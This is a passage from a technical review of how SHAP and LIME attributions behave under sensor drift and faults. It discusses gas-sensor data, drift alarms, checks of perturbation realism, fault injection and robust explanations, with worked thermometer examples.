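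The changing mix of gases could produce the same pattern. If one channel had an average absolute attribution of 4 for ammonia and 1 for every other gas, its overall average would rise from 1.47 in the first batch to 2.28 in the second, a 55% increase without any drift. Çınar and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the gases and matching concentration ranges. Balancing cannot make up for the lack of toluene in batches 3 to 5, so a comparison that includes those batches has to leave toluene out everywhere or accept a different mix.

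The meaning of steady accuracy depends on the training data. A classifier trained on every batch can learn both the early and the late response patterns, and will then stay accurate however far the sensors drift. Its attributions may still differ between batches, because it recognises the same gas by different inputs. For a classifier trained only on early data, steady accuracy would mean that the drift had not yet done harm. A change in attributions counts as an early warning only if accuracy later falls more often after such a change than without one.

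Drift can make a classifier look better than it is. *A study of drift effect in a popular metal oxide sensor* found that, in another public collection of gas measurements, models could identify the gas before its release. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) describes how this can happen, using a wind-tunnel experiment that ran for 16 months. The experimenters presented each gas in a block of consecutive trials while the sensors' resistance in clean air was drifting, so that resistance alone was often enough to identify the gas. A model that relies on it has high accuracy, and its attributions faithfully describe a useless rule. In San Diego the gases came in random order, which limits the problem.

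### Comparing sensors in the same gas

Seifi, Schober and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Sensor-To-Sensor Variations Using Explainable AI*, compared sensors with one another instead of comparing each with its own earlier behaviour. They simulated nominally identical graphene sensors exposed to the same ozone in one chamber. A recurrent neural network estimated the ozone concentration from each sensor's response. The researchers averaged the absolute SHAP values of each sensor's features to build a profile of that sensor, then looked for sensors whose profiles were far from the rest.

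In the test data, five sensors deviated from normal behaviour by 5% to 30%. Deviations above 10% stood out clearly. The sensor with a 5% deviation stood out only when the researchers added up its distances to all the others, and a normal sensor scored almost as high by that measure. The normal sensor did not stand out on two other measures of similarity.

Seifi and colleagues also used the method to clean their training data. Removing the deviating sensors reduced the average error on new data from 6 to 4.4 parts per billion for artificial ozone profiles, and from 9.5 to 8.8 for profiles from Belgian cities. The network estimated the deviating sensors' concentrations less accurately with the city profiles. Seifi and colleagues advise caution with the SHAP values in that case, because SHAP values explain the network's prediction, not the true concentration.

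This design removes most of the ambiguity in the batch comparison because all the sensors share one model and are exposed to the same gas at the same time. Any difference between two profiles must come from the sensors' responses or from error in estimating the SHAP values. But an engineer could also compare the responses directly under these conditions, and Seifi and colleagues don't report how well that would have worked. Comparing either profiles or responses is harder in a city because the sensors measure different air. The experiment also provides little evidence about slow ageing, since the simulated faults were manufacturing differences, which are present from the first day.

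### When a changed attribution is wrong

An attribution can change a great deal and still be correct. A linear model's attribution, $w\,(x-m)$, depends on the coefficient, the reading and the background average, and all three can change between two dates. Suppose a sensor read 10 for a certain dose of gas when it was new, and ageing has since raised all its readings by 3. The engineers later refresh the background data and finally retrain the model:

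| Model | Background data | Reading | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, $w=2$ | Old, $m=8$ | Old, $x=10$ | 4 |
| Old, $w=2$ | Old, $m=8$ | New, $x=13$ | 10 |
| Old, $w=2$ | New, $m=11$ | New, $x=13$ | 4 |
| New, $w=1$ | New, $m=11$ | New, $x=13$ | 2 |

The attribution's rise from 4 to 10 faithfully reflects the changed input, since the increase of 6 is exactly what the drift added to the model's output. The new background data bring the attribution back to 4, which looks like a recovery, although the sensor still reads 3 too high. Retraining then halves the attribution, but the sensor's error stays the same. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would see a modest fall and have no reason to suspect upward drift.

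Refreshing the background data is sometimes right. If the readings had risen by 3 because summer had arrived, the old background would be out of date, and an attribution of 10 would mostly reflect the season. An ageing sensor could produce the same numbers, so the right background depends on whether the engineer wants to explain a difference from the sensor's healthy past or from an ordinary day at this time of year.

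To separate the causes, engineers need to keep the old model and the old background data and change one thing at a time, as in the table. The order of the changes can affect the size of each step, and averaging over the orders avoids an arbitrary choice. *TriGuard* (2025) isolates one of these steps for image models by computing the attributions of the same input twice, with two different starting points. The old copies are especially important when monitoring software retrains the model after detecting drift, as *Integrasi Mlops Untuk Monitoring, Deteksi Drift, Dan Retraining Adaptif* (2026) proposes and tests on the San Diego data.

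Even when the model and the background are fixed, a change in the attribution can come from either the sensor or the air. Comparing readings taken at the same known gas concentration separates the two. In the San Diego data, one could compare the attributions for, say, 100 parts per million of ammonia in the first and last batches. In a linear model, the part of the attribution unrelated to drift is the same in both batches and cancels in the difference, so the comparison isolates the drift even when the background average is badly chosen. A sensor in the field would need a calibration gas or a reference instrument beside it to make this comparison.

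An attribution is wrong, rather than just changed, if it misstates how the model responds to the change the engineer is asking about. Checking this requires testing the model. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested isolation forests used to detect fraudulent payments, with an explanation method that calculates feature importance from the trees' splits. Ozechi replaced each payment's five most important features with their medians from the training period and measured how far the anomaly score moved. For a forest that was never retrained, this movement shrank by 9.1% over four successive periods, although the feature ranking changed little from one period to the next. The medians stayed fixed while the data drifted, so the test itself may account for some of the decline.

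Retraining had a larger effect. When Ozechi applied the old forest's explanations to retrained forests, the features in those explanations moved the score only 72% to 77% as much as the features in the retrained forests' own explanations. Randomly chosen features moved it only about a fifteenth as much as those from the old explanations. The study concerns payments and doesn't use SHAP, but an engineer who stores explanations with gas readings has the same reason to record which version of the model each explanation describes.

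### Attribution changes as a drift alarm

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, argue for monitoring attributions. They compute SHAP values for old and new data and train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it succeeds, the model is using its inputs differently. In one simulation, they shifted an input that was unrelated to the target. A test on the inputs detected the shift, while the attributions and predictions stayed the same. In another, the model predicted the product of two inputs, and they changed only the correlation between those inputs, from 0 to 0.2. Separate tests on the two inputs detected no change in 50,000 samples, but both inputs' attributions had clearly changed.

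Mougan and colleagues' comparison shows that a joint test on both inputs also detects the second change. The advantage of testing attributions over a good input test is therefore that attributions are unaffected by changes in inputs the model doesn't use. For a linear model with marginal replacement and a fixed background, the attribution of a single input is its reading, shifted and rescaled. The standard test for comparing two distributions then gives the same result for readings and attributions, unless the coefficient is zero. Disregarding unused inputs avoids false alarms about the model, but it also hides a failing sensor that the next version of the model may need.

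Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found evidence against relying on attributions to detect drift. They added noise to the inputs of random forests and XGBoost models and checked whether TreeSHAP's most important features changed. They left out LIME because its explanations vary with its random samples, which would make drift hard to recognise. On household spending survey data, the random forest's five most important features kept their order and average values, although a classifier that compared old and new inputs detected the drift in every portion of the data.

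Zafar and colleagues count this as a blind spot. The unchanged SHAP values may equally be correct, because the model performed as well as before, with an 87% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. Tree models often behave this way because they compare each reading with fixed thresholds. As long as no reading crosses a threshold, neither the output nor the SHAP values can change.

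The objection is stronger on their synthetic data, where the random forest's score on the same measure fell from 94.7% to 84.6% but the five most important features kept their order. On data about criminal defendants, drift in the recorded age and race raised the false positive rate in the protected group from 38% to 70%, yet age was outside the top five both before and after. These failures count more against ranking average attributions than against attributions in general, because a ranking discards most of the information. Mougan and colleagues compare whole distributions of attributions, which can change while the order of the averages stays the same.

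Zafar and colleagues' system combines several signals and raised an alert in all 22 tests. Every test contained drift, so we can't tell from the results how often it would raise a false alarm, a risk they acknowledge. One signal is a simple decision tree that imitates the model and is retrained on the drifted data. Small changes in the data can rearrange such a tree, so it may change even when nothing important has happened.

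Attributions do not reliably show which sensor has drifted. In the thermometer alarm from the first example, marginal replacement gives each sensor an attribution of −0.1 on a hot day when both correctly read 3. If sensor 2 drifts and reads 5 instead, sensor 1's attribution falls to −6.1, although its reading has not changed. An alarm based on attributions would report both sensors, while comparing each sensor's readings with its readings on equally hot days would identify only sensor 2.

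For ageing gas sensors, it therefore makes sense to monitor the inputs first. Mahinnezhad does this in *Enhancing Sensor Systems Through Sensor Drift Identification and Compensation* with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. Attributions can then help judge which detected changes affect the model most. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses SHAP this way for supply-chain forecasts, to diagnose drift and choose a remedy. With 128 inputs, alarms based on either inputs or attributions need a strict threshold, because separate tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would raise about six alarms per batch when nothing has changed.

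Neither alarm detects a change in the relation between the readings and the true value if the readings look the same as before. Mougan and colleagues state this limit for their own method. In Helsinki, an ozone model could fail this way if traffic emissions changed and the same weather began to produce a different amount of ozone. Detecting the failure would require occasional measurements of the ozone itself.

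## Checks that could detect a mismatch

An engineer has to test whether the perturbation source suits the fault, because neither the size nor the steadiness of an attribution shows this. The tests range from the easiest, rerunning the software, to the hardest, which requires an accurate imitation of the fault.

### Repeating the explanation with new seeds

LIME draws its altered inputs at random, and Kernel SHAP usually samples subsets of inputs instead of evaluating every subset. Two runs on the same reading therefore give slightly different attributions. An engineer can measure this noise by repeating the explanation with several random seeds (the numbers that start the random-number generator), keeping everything else the same, and recording how much each attribution varies. If two explanations differ by less than this variation, the difference may be only noise.

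Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured the noise on census data, for a random forest that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Across 120 people, age's share of the total attribution typically changed by 0.09 percentage points between two runs of Kernel SHAP and by 0.44 points between two runs of LIME. Kernel SHAP also ranked the features more consistently, with a rank correlation between two runs of 0.997, compared with 0.944 for LIME, where 1 means the orders were identical.

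LIME used 5,000 altered inputs per explanation, while Kernel SHAP used 60,000 (1,500 subsets with 40 background rows each). Sampling error normally shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so using 60,000 inputs might have reduced LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5.

Patel then replaced each age with the midpoint of an age range, much as a low-resolution sensor rounds its readings, and tried six ways of forming the ranges. Kernel SHAP's attribution for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its seed noise. LIME's changed by more than its seed noise in only two of the six cases, and without repeated runs, the changes in the other four could have been mistaken for clear effects. The median of LIME's measure of fit stayed between 0.543 and 0.545, even where the attribution for age had clearly changed.

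Variation between random seeds cannot be used to detect a mismatch. The attributions of 8.9 and −0.1 for the two thermometers came from an exact formula, so every repetition would give the same numbers and identify the same wrong sensor. Drawing more samples reduces the variation but does not change the source of the perturbations.

### Changing the background data

Kernel SHAP's seed determines which subsets it samples, so the engineer has to vary the background data separately. In *GroupSegment-SHAP*, Kim and Park (2026) used ten different background sets to explain one test sample from each of four datasets (phone motion sensors, a power transformer, heart recordings and share prices). They compared the explanations by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of attributions have the same proportions. Kernel SHAP was the most sensitive of the six methods to the choice of background.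 Their own method, which treats related variables over a stretch of time as a single input, gave consistently similar results. Four test samples are too few to establish a general ranking.

Redrawing the background at random from one archive can miss a mismatch. If the engineer explains the thermometer alarm with 100 randomly chosen days as background, the healthy sensor's attribution averages 8.9 across redraws, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, so every redraw would attribute the alarm to the healthy sensor. Limiting the background to equally hot days changes the sensor's attribution to −0.1, and the cosine similarity between the two explanations is about −0.02.

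Deliberately changing the background is therefore more informative. An engineer could vary it by season, by load, or from before to after a maintenance visit. If the ranking changes, the explanation depends on the background, and the engineer must choose which comparison to make. If the ranking stays the same, the backgrounds may still share a flaw, such as containing no day as hot as today.

### Comparing altered inputs with healthy and degraded data

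The engineer can also save the altered inputs and compare them with recorded readings, using any of three common measures.

In a classifier test, the engineer trains a classifier to tell altered inputs from recorded ones, using equal numbers of each, and measures its accuracy on examples held back from training. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier found no difference, either because there is none or because it was too weak to find it.

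Density estimation fits a smooth probability density to the recorded inputs and calculates the average log density at the altered ones. A low value means the altered inputs lie where recorded ones are rare. A high value is less conclusive, because normally distributed data are densest at their average, and replacing every reading with its average would therefore score higher than real data.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares similarities within and between the two collections:

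$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two random altered inputs, $y$ and $y'$ are two random recorded ones, and $k$ measures similarity. A common choice is $k(a,b)=\exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2h^2)$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this choice, MMD is zero only if both collections come from the same distribution. The engineer can check whether a measured value is too large to be chance by shuffling the labels "altered" and "recorded" many times and recalculating MMD each time.

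All three measures depend on which recorded data the engineer uses. Take pairs of thermometer readings from the whole year, and alter each pair by replacing one of its readings. The table gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier when it compares the altered pairs with healthy pairs and with two kinds of degraded pairs:

| Altered pairs | Against healthy pairs | Against pairs with sensor 2 stuck at 0 | Against pairs in which sensor 2 replays old readings |
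|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 76% | 100% | 50% |
| Conditional replacement | 50% | 100% | 76% |

Conditional replacement produces pairs of readings that are indistinguishable from healthy data, but a classifier can always tell them from pairs with a stuck sensor, because the stuck reading is always exactly 0. Marginal replacement fails the comparison with healthy data but reproduces the replay fault exactly, because both combine a current reading with an unrelated old one. An engineer who compared perturbations only with healthy data would therefore reject marginal replacement, the only source that imitates the replay fault.

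Published checks mostly compare perturbed data with healthy or training data. Ademi and colleagues measured how far altered face images lay from typical ones in a neural network's internal representation, where a lower score means a more typical image. Images from one of their generators scored 398, slightly more typical than real images that the network had not seen in training, which scored 413. Images with grey patches scored 611. Those with black patches scored 717, worse than the 640 for photographs of unrelated objects. This comparison doesn't test whether the generator's images resemble what a dirty camera would record.

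The measures can also contradict one another, so relying on only one can be misleading. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the parts of a time series that an explanation had selected and replaced the rest in four ways. On one synthetic dataset, random values from the data gave the best MMD, at 0.009, compared with 0.078 for their own generator. But they also gave the worst density score of the four and the worst Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two densities.

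If a fault is still present, the latest readings can serve as the degraded data. Altered inputs meant to imitate the fault should resemble those readings, while inputs meant to represent a repaired sensor should resemble healthy readings under today's conditions.

### Testing each sensor given the others

In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2021) look for the faulty sensor directly, without explaining a model. For each sensor, they test whether the distribution of its readings, given those of all the other sensors, differs between a healthy sample and a recent one. They had in mind attacks such as replaying yesterday's readings from one sensor, which leaves that sensor's own distribution intact but breaks its relation to the other sensors.

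The test uses the slope of the logarithm of the probability density. If $x_{-j}$ stands for all readings except sensor $j$'s, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x_j\mid x_{-j})=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j}\log p(x),$$

because the two logarithms differ only by $\log p(x_{-j})$, which does not depend on $x_j$. One model of the joint density therefore supplies the slopes for all sensors at once. The procedure has four steps:

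1. Fit one density to the healthy readings and another to the recent ones.
2. For each sensor, average the squared difference between the two slopes.
3. Repeatedly draw two random samples from the pooled readings to find out how large this average becomes by chance, and report a fault if any sensor exceeds a strict threshold.
4. Name the sensor with the largest average.

Kulinski and colleagues simulated networks of 25 sensors and shuffled one sensor's readings in time, which has the same effect as replaying old ones. They varied the mutual information between this sensor and the others, a measure of how much the others reveal about it. For normally distributed readings, a value of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between the sensor and its best prediction from the others, and 0.01 to a correlation of about 0.14. The thermometer pair would have 0.83. Precision is the share of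 reports that named the right sensor, and recall is the share of faults that the method both detected and located:

| Mutual information | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

A test of each sensor by itself had a recall of zero in every case, as expected, because shuffling leaves each sensor's own distribution unchanged. The conditional test works well for sensors with overlapping information, but it misses most faults in a sensor whose readings are hard to predict from the others. Locating three faulty sensors at once was harder, even though the researchers gave the method the number of faulty sensors. At a mutual information of 0.2, precision was between 0.44 and 0.74, depending on how the sensors were connected.

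The two thermometers show why the test needs more than one reading. On the hot day, the input is $(3,0)$. Given a reading of 0 from the stuck sensor 2, sensor 1 should read about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.436, so its reading of 3 is 6.9 standard deviations too high. Given a reading of 3 from sensor 1, sensor 2 should read about 2.7, so its reading of 0 is 6.2 standard deviations too low. Each reading is practically impossible given the other, and the healthy sensor's reading is slightly further from its expected value than the stuck sensor's.

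A run of readings can identify the faulty sensor for some faults but not others. If sensor 2 stays stuck while the weather changes, its readings stop varying, which identifies it at once. If it replays old readings, the run does not show which sensor is faulty, because the two series are unrelated and have the same distribution. The statistic from step 2 is then about 45 for both sensors. Adding a third thermometer with the same correlations identifies the faulty sensor, because the statistic is then about 79 for that sensor and 21 for each healthy one.

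A constant offset is harder to locate. Over a run of typical weather, the faulty sensor's statistic is only 1.23 times the healthy one's. Over a run of hot days on which the two sensors average 3 and 0, the healthy sensor's statistic is larger by the same factor. This happens because the test compares hot days with an average year, which is also why marginal replacement made the same error.

Kulinski and colleagues simulated faults by shuffling the readings of single sensors in a public set of gas-sensor data from a home, where conditions change over time even without a fault. When they kept the data in time order, the basic method reported a fault in every test, whether there was one or not. For a second version, they set the threshold using unbroken stretches of healthy data, which include these natural changes. That version located only 2.3% of the faults, and only 11% of its reports were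 correct.

When the researchers shuffled all the readings, which removes gradual changes but keeps the relations between sensors, the second version located 75% of the faults with a precision of 57%. The relations were therefore informative enough, but in the original order, natural changes over time hid the faults. Kulinski and colleagues conclude that separating harmful from harmless shifts may be impossible without further assumptions. They did not test drift or stuck readings, and slow drift would probably be even harder to separate from seasonal change.

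### Injecting known faults

The most direct check is to deliberately damage healthy recordings and see whether the explanation identifies the damage. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) provides suitable faults in SensorFault-Bench. The software can add drift, noise or a spike, weaken a signal, freeze a sensor, delete readings, and stretch or compress part of a recording in time. Severity ranges from 0, which leaves the recording unchanged, to 1.

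Windmann and colleagues use the faults to test forecasts, not explanations. They found that accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to behaviour under faults. On road-traffic data, for example, the most accurate of seven forecasting models on clean data had the second-largest relative increase in error when sensors failed. An engineer can reuse the faults to test an explanation:

1. Take a healthy recording and keep an unchanged copy.
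2. Add one fault to one sensor in the other copy.
3. Explain the model's output for the damaged copy, with the perturbation source intended for real use.
4. Check whether the damaged sensor ranks first, and compare its attribution with the difference between the model's outputs for the two copies.
5. Repeat this for every sensor, several kinds and sizes of fault, and a range of operating conditions, and include some undamaged recordings.

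The unchanged copy provides the reading that the sensor would have given without the fault, which the engineer with the two thermometers didn't have. Since only one sensor differs between the copies, the whole difference in output is due to that sensor. The test damages every sensor in turn because, if sensor 2 were always at fault, a method that always attributed the difference to sensor 2 would pass.

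The result of such a test can be calculated for the thermometer alarm. The table shows the share of days on which SHAP with marginal replacement ranks sensor 2 first, for two choices of background data. It covers five of the faults, each applied to sensor 2 at its highest severity on random days of the year. The frozen reading is assumed to be old enough to be unrelated to today's temperature.

| Fault in sensor 2 | Background from the whole year | Background from days with today's true temperature |
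|---|---|---|
| Spike of 7.5 standard deviations | over 99% | over 99% |
| Drift of 0.75 standard deviations | 64% | 91% |
| Noise as large as the normal variation | 64% | 81% |
| Frozen at an old reading | 50% | 86% |
| Signal weakened to a quarter | 7% | 74% |

If the engineer tested only spikes, both backgrounds would look excellent. The mismatch is clearest when the signal is weakened, because this pulls the faulty reading towards the yearly average. Averaging the scores for all five faults would partly hide this failure, so the engineer should report each kind of fault separately.

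The test can show only that an explanation finds the faults testers chose to inject. Windmann and colleagues advise checking results against recorded faults from the intended system, because equal severity settings may not correspond to equal physical damage. They also leave out combined faults and controller reactions. In the tests on industrial plants with known faults, controller reactions often shifted attributions away from the source of the fault. Adding damage to an existing recording cannot reproduce these reactions.

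### Why further perturbation is a poor judge

Many researchers score explanations without using known faults as a reference. In a deletion test, they replace the inputs that have the largest attributions and measure how far the model's output or accuracy falls. A large fall counts as evidence that the explanation found the important inputs. But if the replacement values come from the same perturbation source that the explanation used, the test relies on the same assumptions and can give a wrong explanation a good score.

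For the thermometer alarm, a deletion test that replaces readings with their averages gives a perfect score to the explanation that attributes the alarm to the healthy sensor. The shift-faithfulness score for images from dirty cameras was similarly circular.

Ademi and colleagues scored explanations by replacing parts of an image with black, grey, the average colour, blur or generated content. Each kind of explanation tended to score best when the test used the same replacement that had produced it. Ademi and colleagues therefore hesitate to draw firm conclusions from these scores.

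Kim and Park used average values from the background data both to compute their explanations and to score them. Their method had the best deletion score on all four datasets. On the transformer data, using zeros or noise instead lowered its score by less than 5%, but they do not report how the competing methods would have changed. They also tested on synthetic data with known relevant inputs, which avoids this circularity. The overlap between the highlighted and true inputs was 0.40 for their method and 0.32 for the next best, where 1 is a perfect match. As they acknowledge, they built the true patterns from the same kind of blocks that their method looks for, which may have favoured it.

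A deletion score can also reflect the model's behavior more than the quality of the explanation. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) compared deleting the most important points of a time series first with deleting the least important first. The score is the average difference in predicted probability between the two orders, so higher is better. On one two-class dataset, a common attribution method scored 0.205 when zeros replaced the deleted points. Adjusting for differences between classes reduced this to almost nothing, which implies a score of about 0.41 for one class and about zero for the other.

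They suspect that the model had learned to associate the replacement values with one of the classes. If the model already classifies a flat line as class A, flattening a class A recording will not change the prediction, even if the explanation identified the right points. A fault detector is likely to behave this way, since average readings usually look healthy. Deleting inputs could then lower the detector's output for a faulty plant but would barely change it for a healthy one.

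Changing the replacement values shows how much a score depends on them, but not which values are right. Injecting faults avoids this problem because the engineer knows what the explanation should show before running it.

### Realistic samplers for LIME

If the checks reveal a mismatch, the engineer can try to repair the explanation, for instance by using more realistic altered inputs. One version of POMELO, the LIME extension by Ademi and colleagues, produces them with a normalizing flow, a reversible neural network that converts an image into a list of random-looking numbers and back. POMELO moves these numbers part of the way towards a random list and converts the result into a new image. Since this changes the whole image, POMELO records the amount of change in each region instead of a 1 or a 0, and fits LIME's linear model to these amounts.

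Ademi and colleagues tested POMELO on a network that recognises hair colour in photographs of celebrities. POMELO's explanations overlapped more than ordinary LIME's with hand-drawn outlines of the relevant regions. This overlap shows that the explanations look sensible, but the network may have used something else in the picture. The flow took about 5 seconds to produce 1,000 altered images, compared with 2 seconds for simple replacements.

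Features that always occur together also change together in POMELO's images. Ademi and colleagues point out that if every blond person had blue eyes, POMELO would highlight both the hair and the eyes. They see this as a way to discover misleading patterns in the training data. It is a drawback with redundant sensors, because a generator trained on healthy readings changes all their readings together, leaving the linear model little basis for separating them.

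A generator can also produce unrealistic samples when the input is faulty. For example, a simple generator for the two thermometers might move the input $(3,0)$ halfway towards random healthy pairs. The new pairs would still disagree by 1.5 on average, more than three times the standard deviation of a healthy disagreement. If POMELO's linear model weights them all equally, it gives almost the entire attribution to sensor 1, the healthy one. Training the generator on degraded readings as well could make its output more relevant, but the engineer would need enough examples of the fault.

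### Explanations fitted to hold under shift

Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, take a different approach with a method called ROPE. They look for a simple model $g$ that imitates the complicated model $f$ even after the inputs have shifted:

$$\min_g\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,g(x+\delta)\big)\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is a shift added to the inputs, $\Delta$ is the set of shifts the user considers possible, and $\ell$ measures the disagreement between the two models. ROPE chooses the $g$ that minimizes the largest disagreement over all shifts in $\Delta$. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that this made explanations more robust without making them less accurate on the original data.

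This suits a sensor with a constant offset if $\Delta$ includes offsets of the right size. It suits a stuck sensor less well, because a stuck sensor's error changes with the true value. The user therefore still has to describe the likely faults in advance, as with fault injection.

Even with the right set of shifts, a robust explanation may be uninformative. Suppose $\Delta$ allows sensor 2 to read too high or too low by up to 3, $g$ is linear, and $\ell$ is the squared error. Reversing the signs of both readings leaves the alarm unchanged and turns each upward offset into a downward one. A linear model with slopes $b_1$ and $b_2$ therefore has the same worst-case error as one with slopes $-b_1$ and $-b_2$, and the best model is midway between them, with both slopes at zero. ROPE would approximate the alarm with a constant and attribute nothing to either thermometer.

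ROPE can fit rules instead of a linear model. A rule such as "the alarm is high when sensor 1 reads above 2 and sensor 2 reads below 1" would describe the alarm on the hot day much better. The rule would be equally true if sensor 1 had drifted upwards on an average day.
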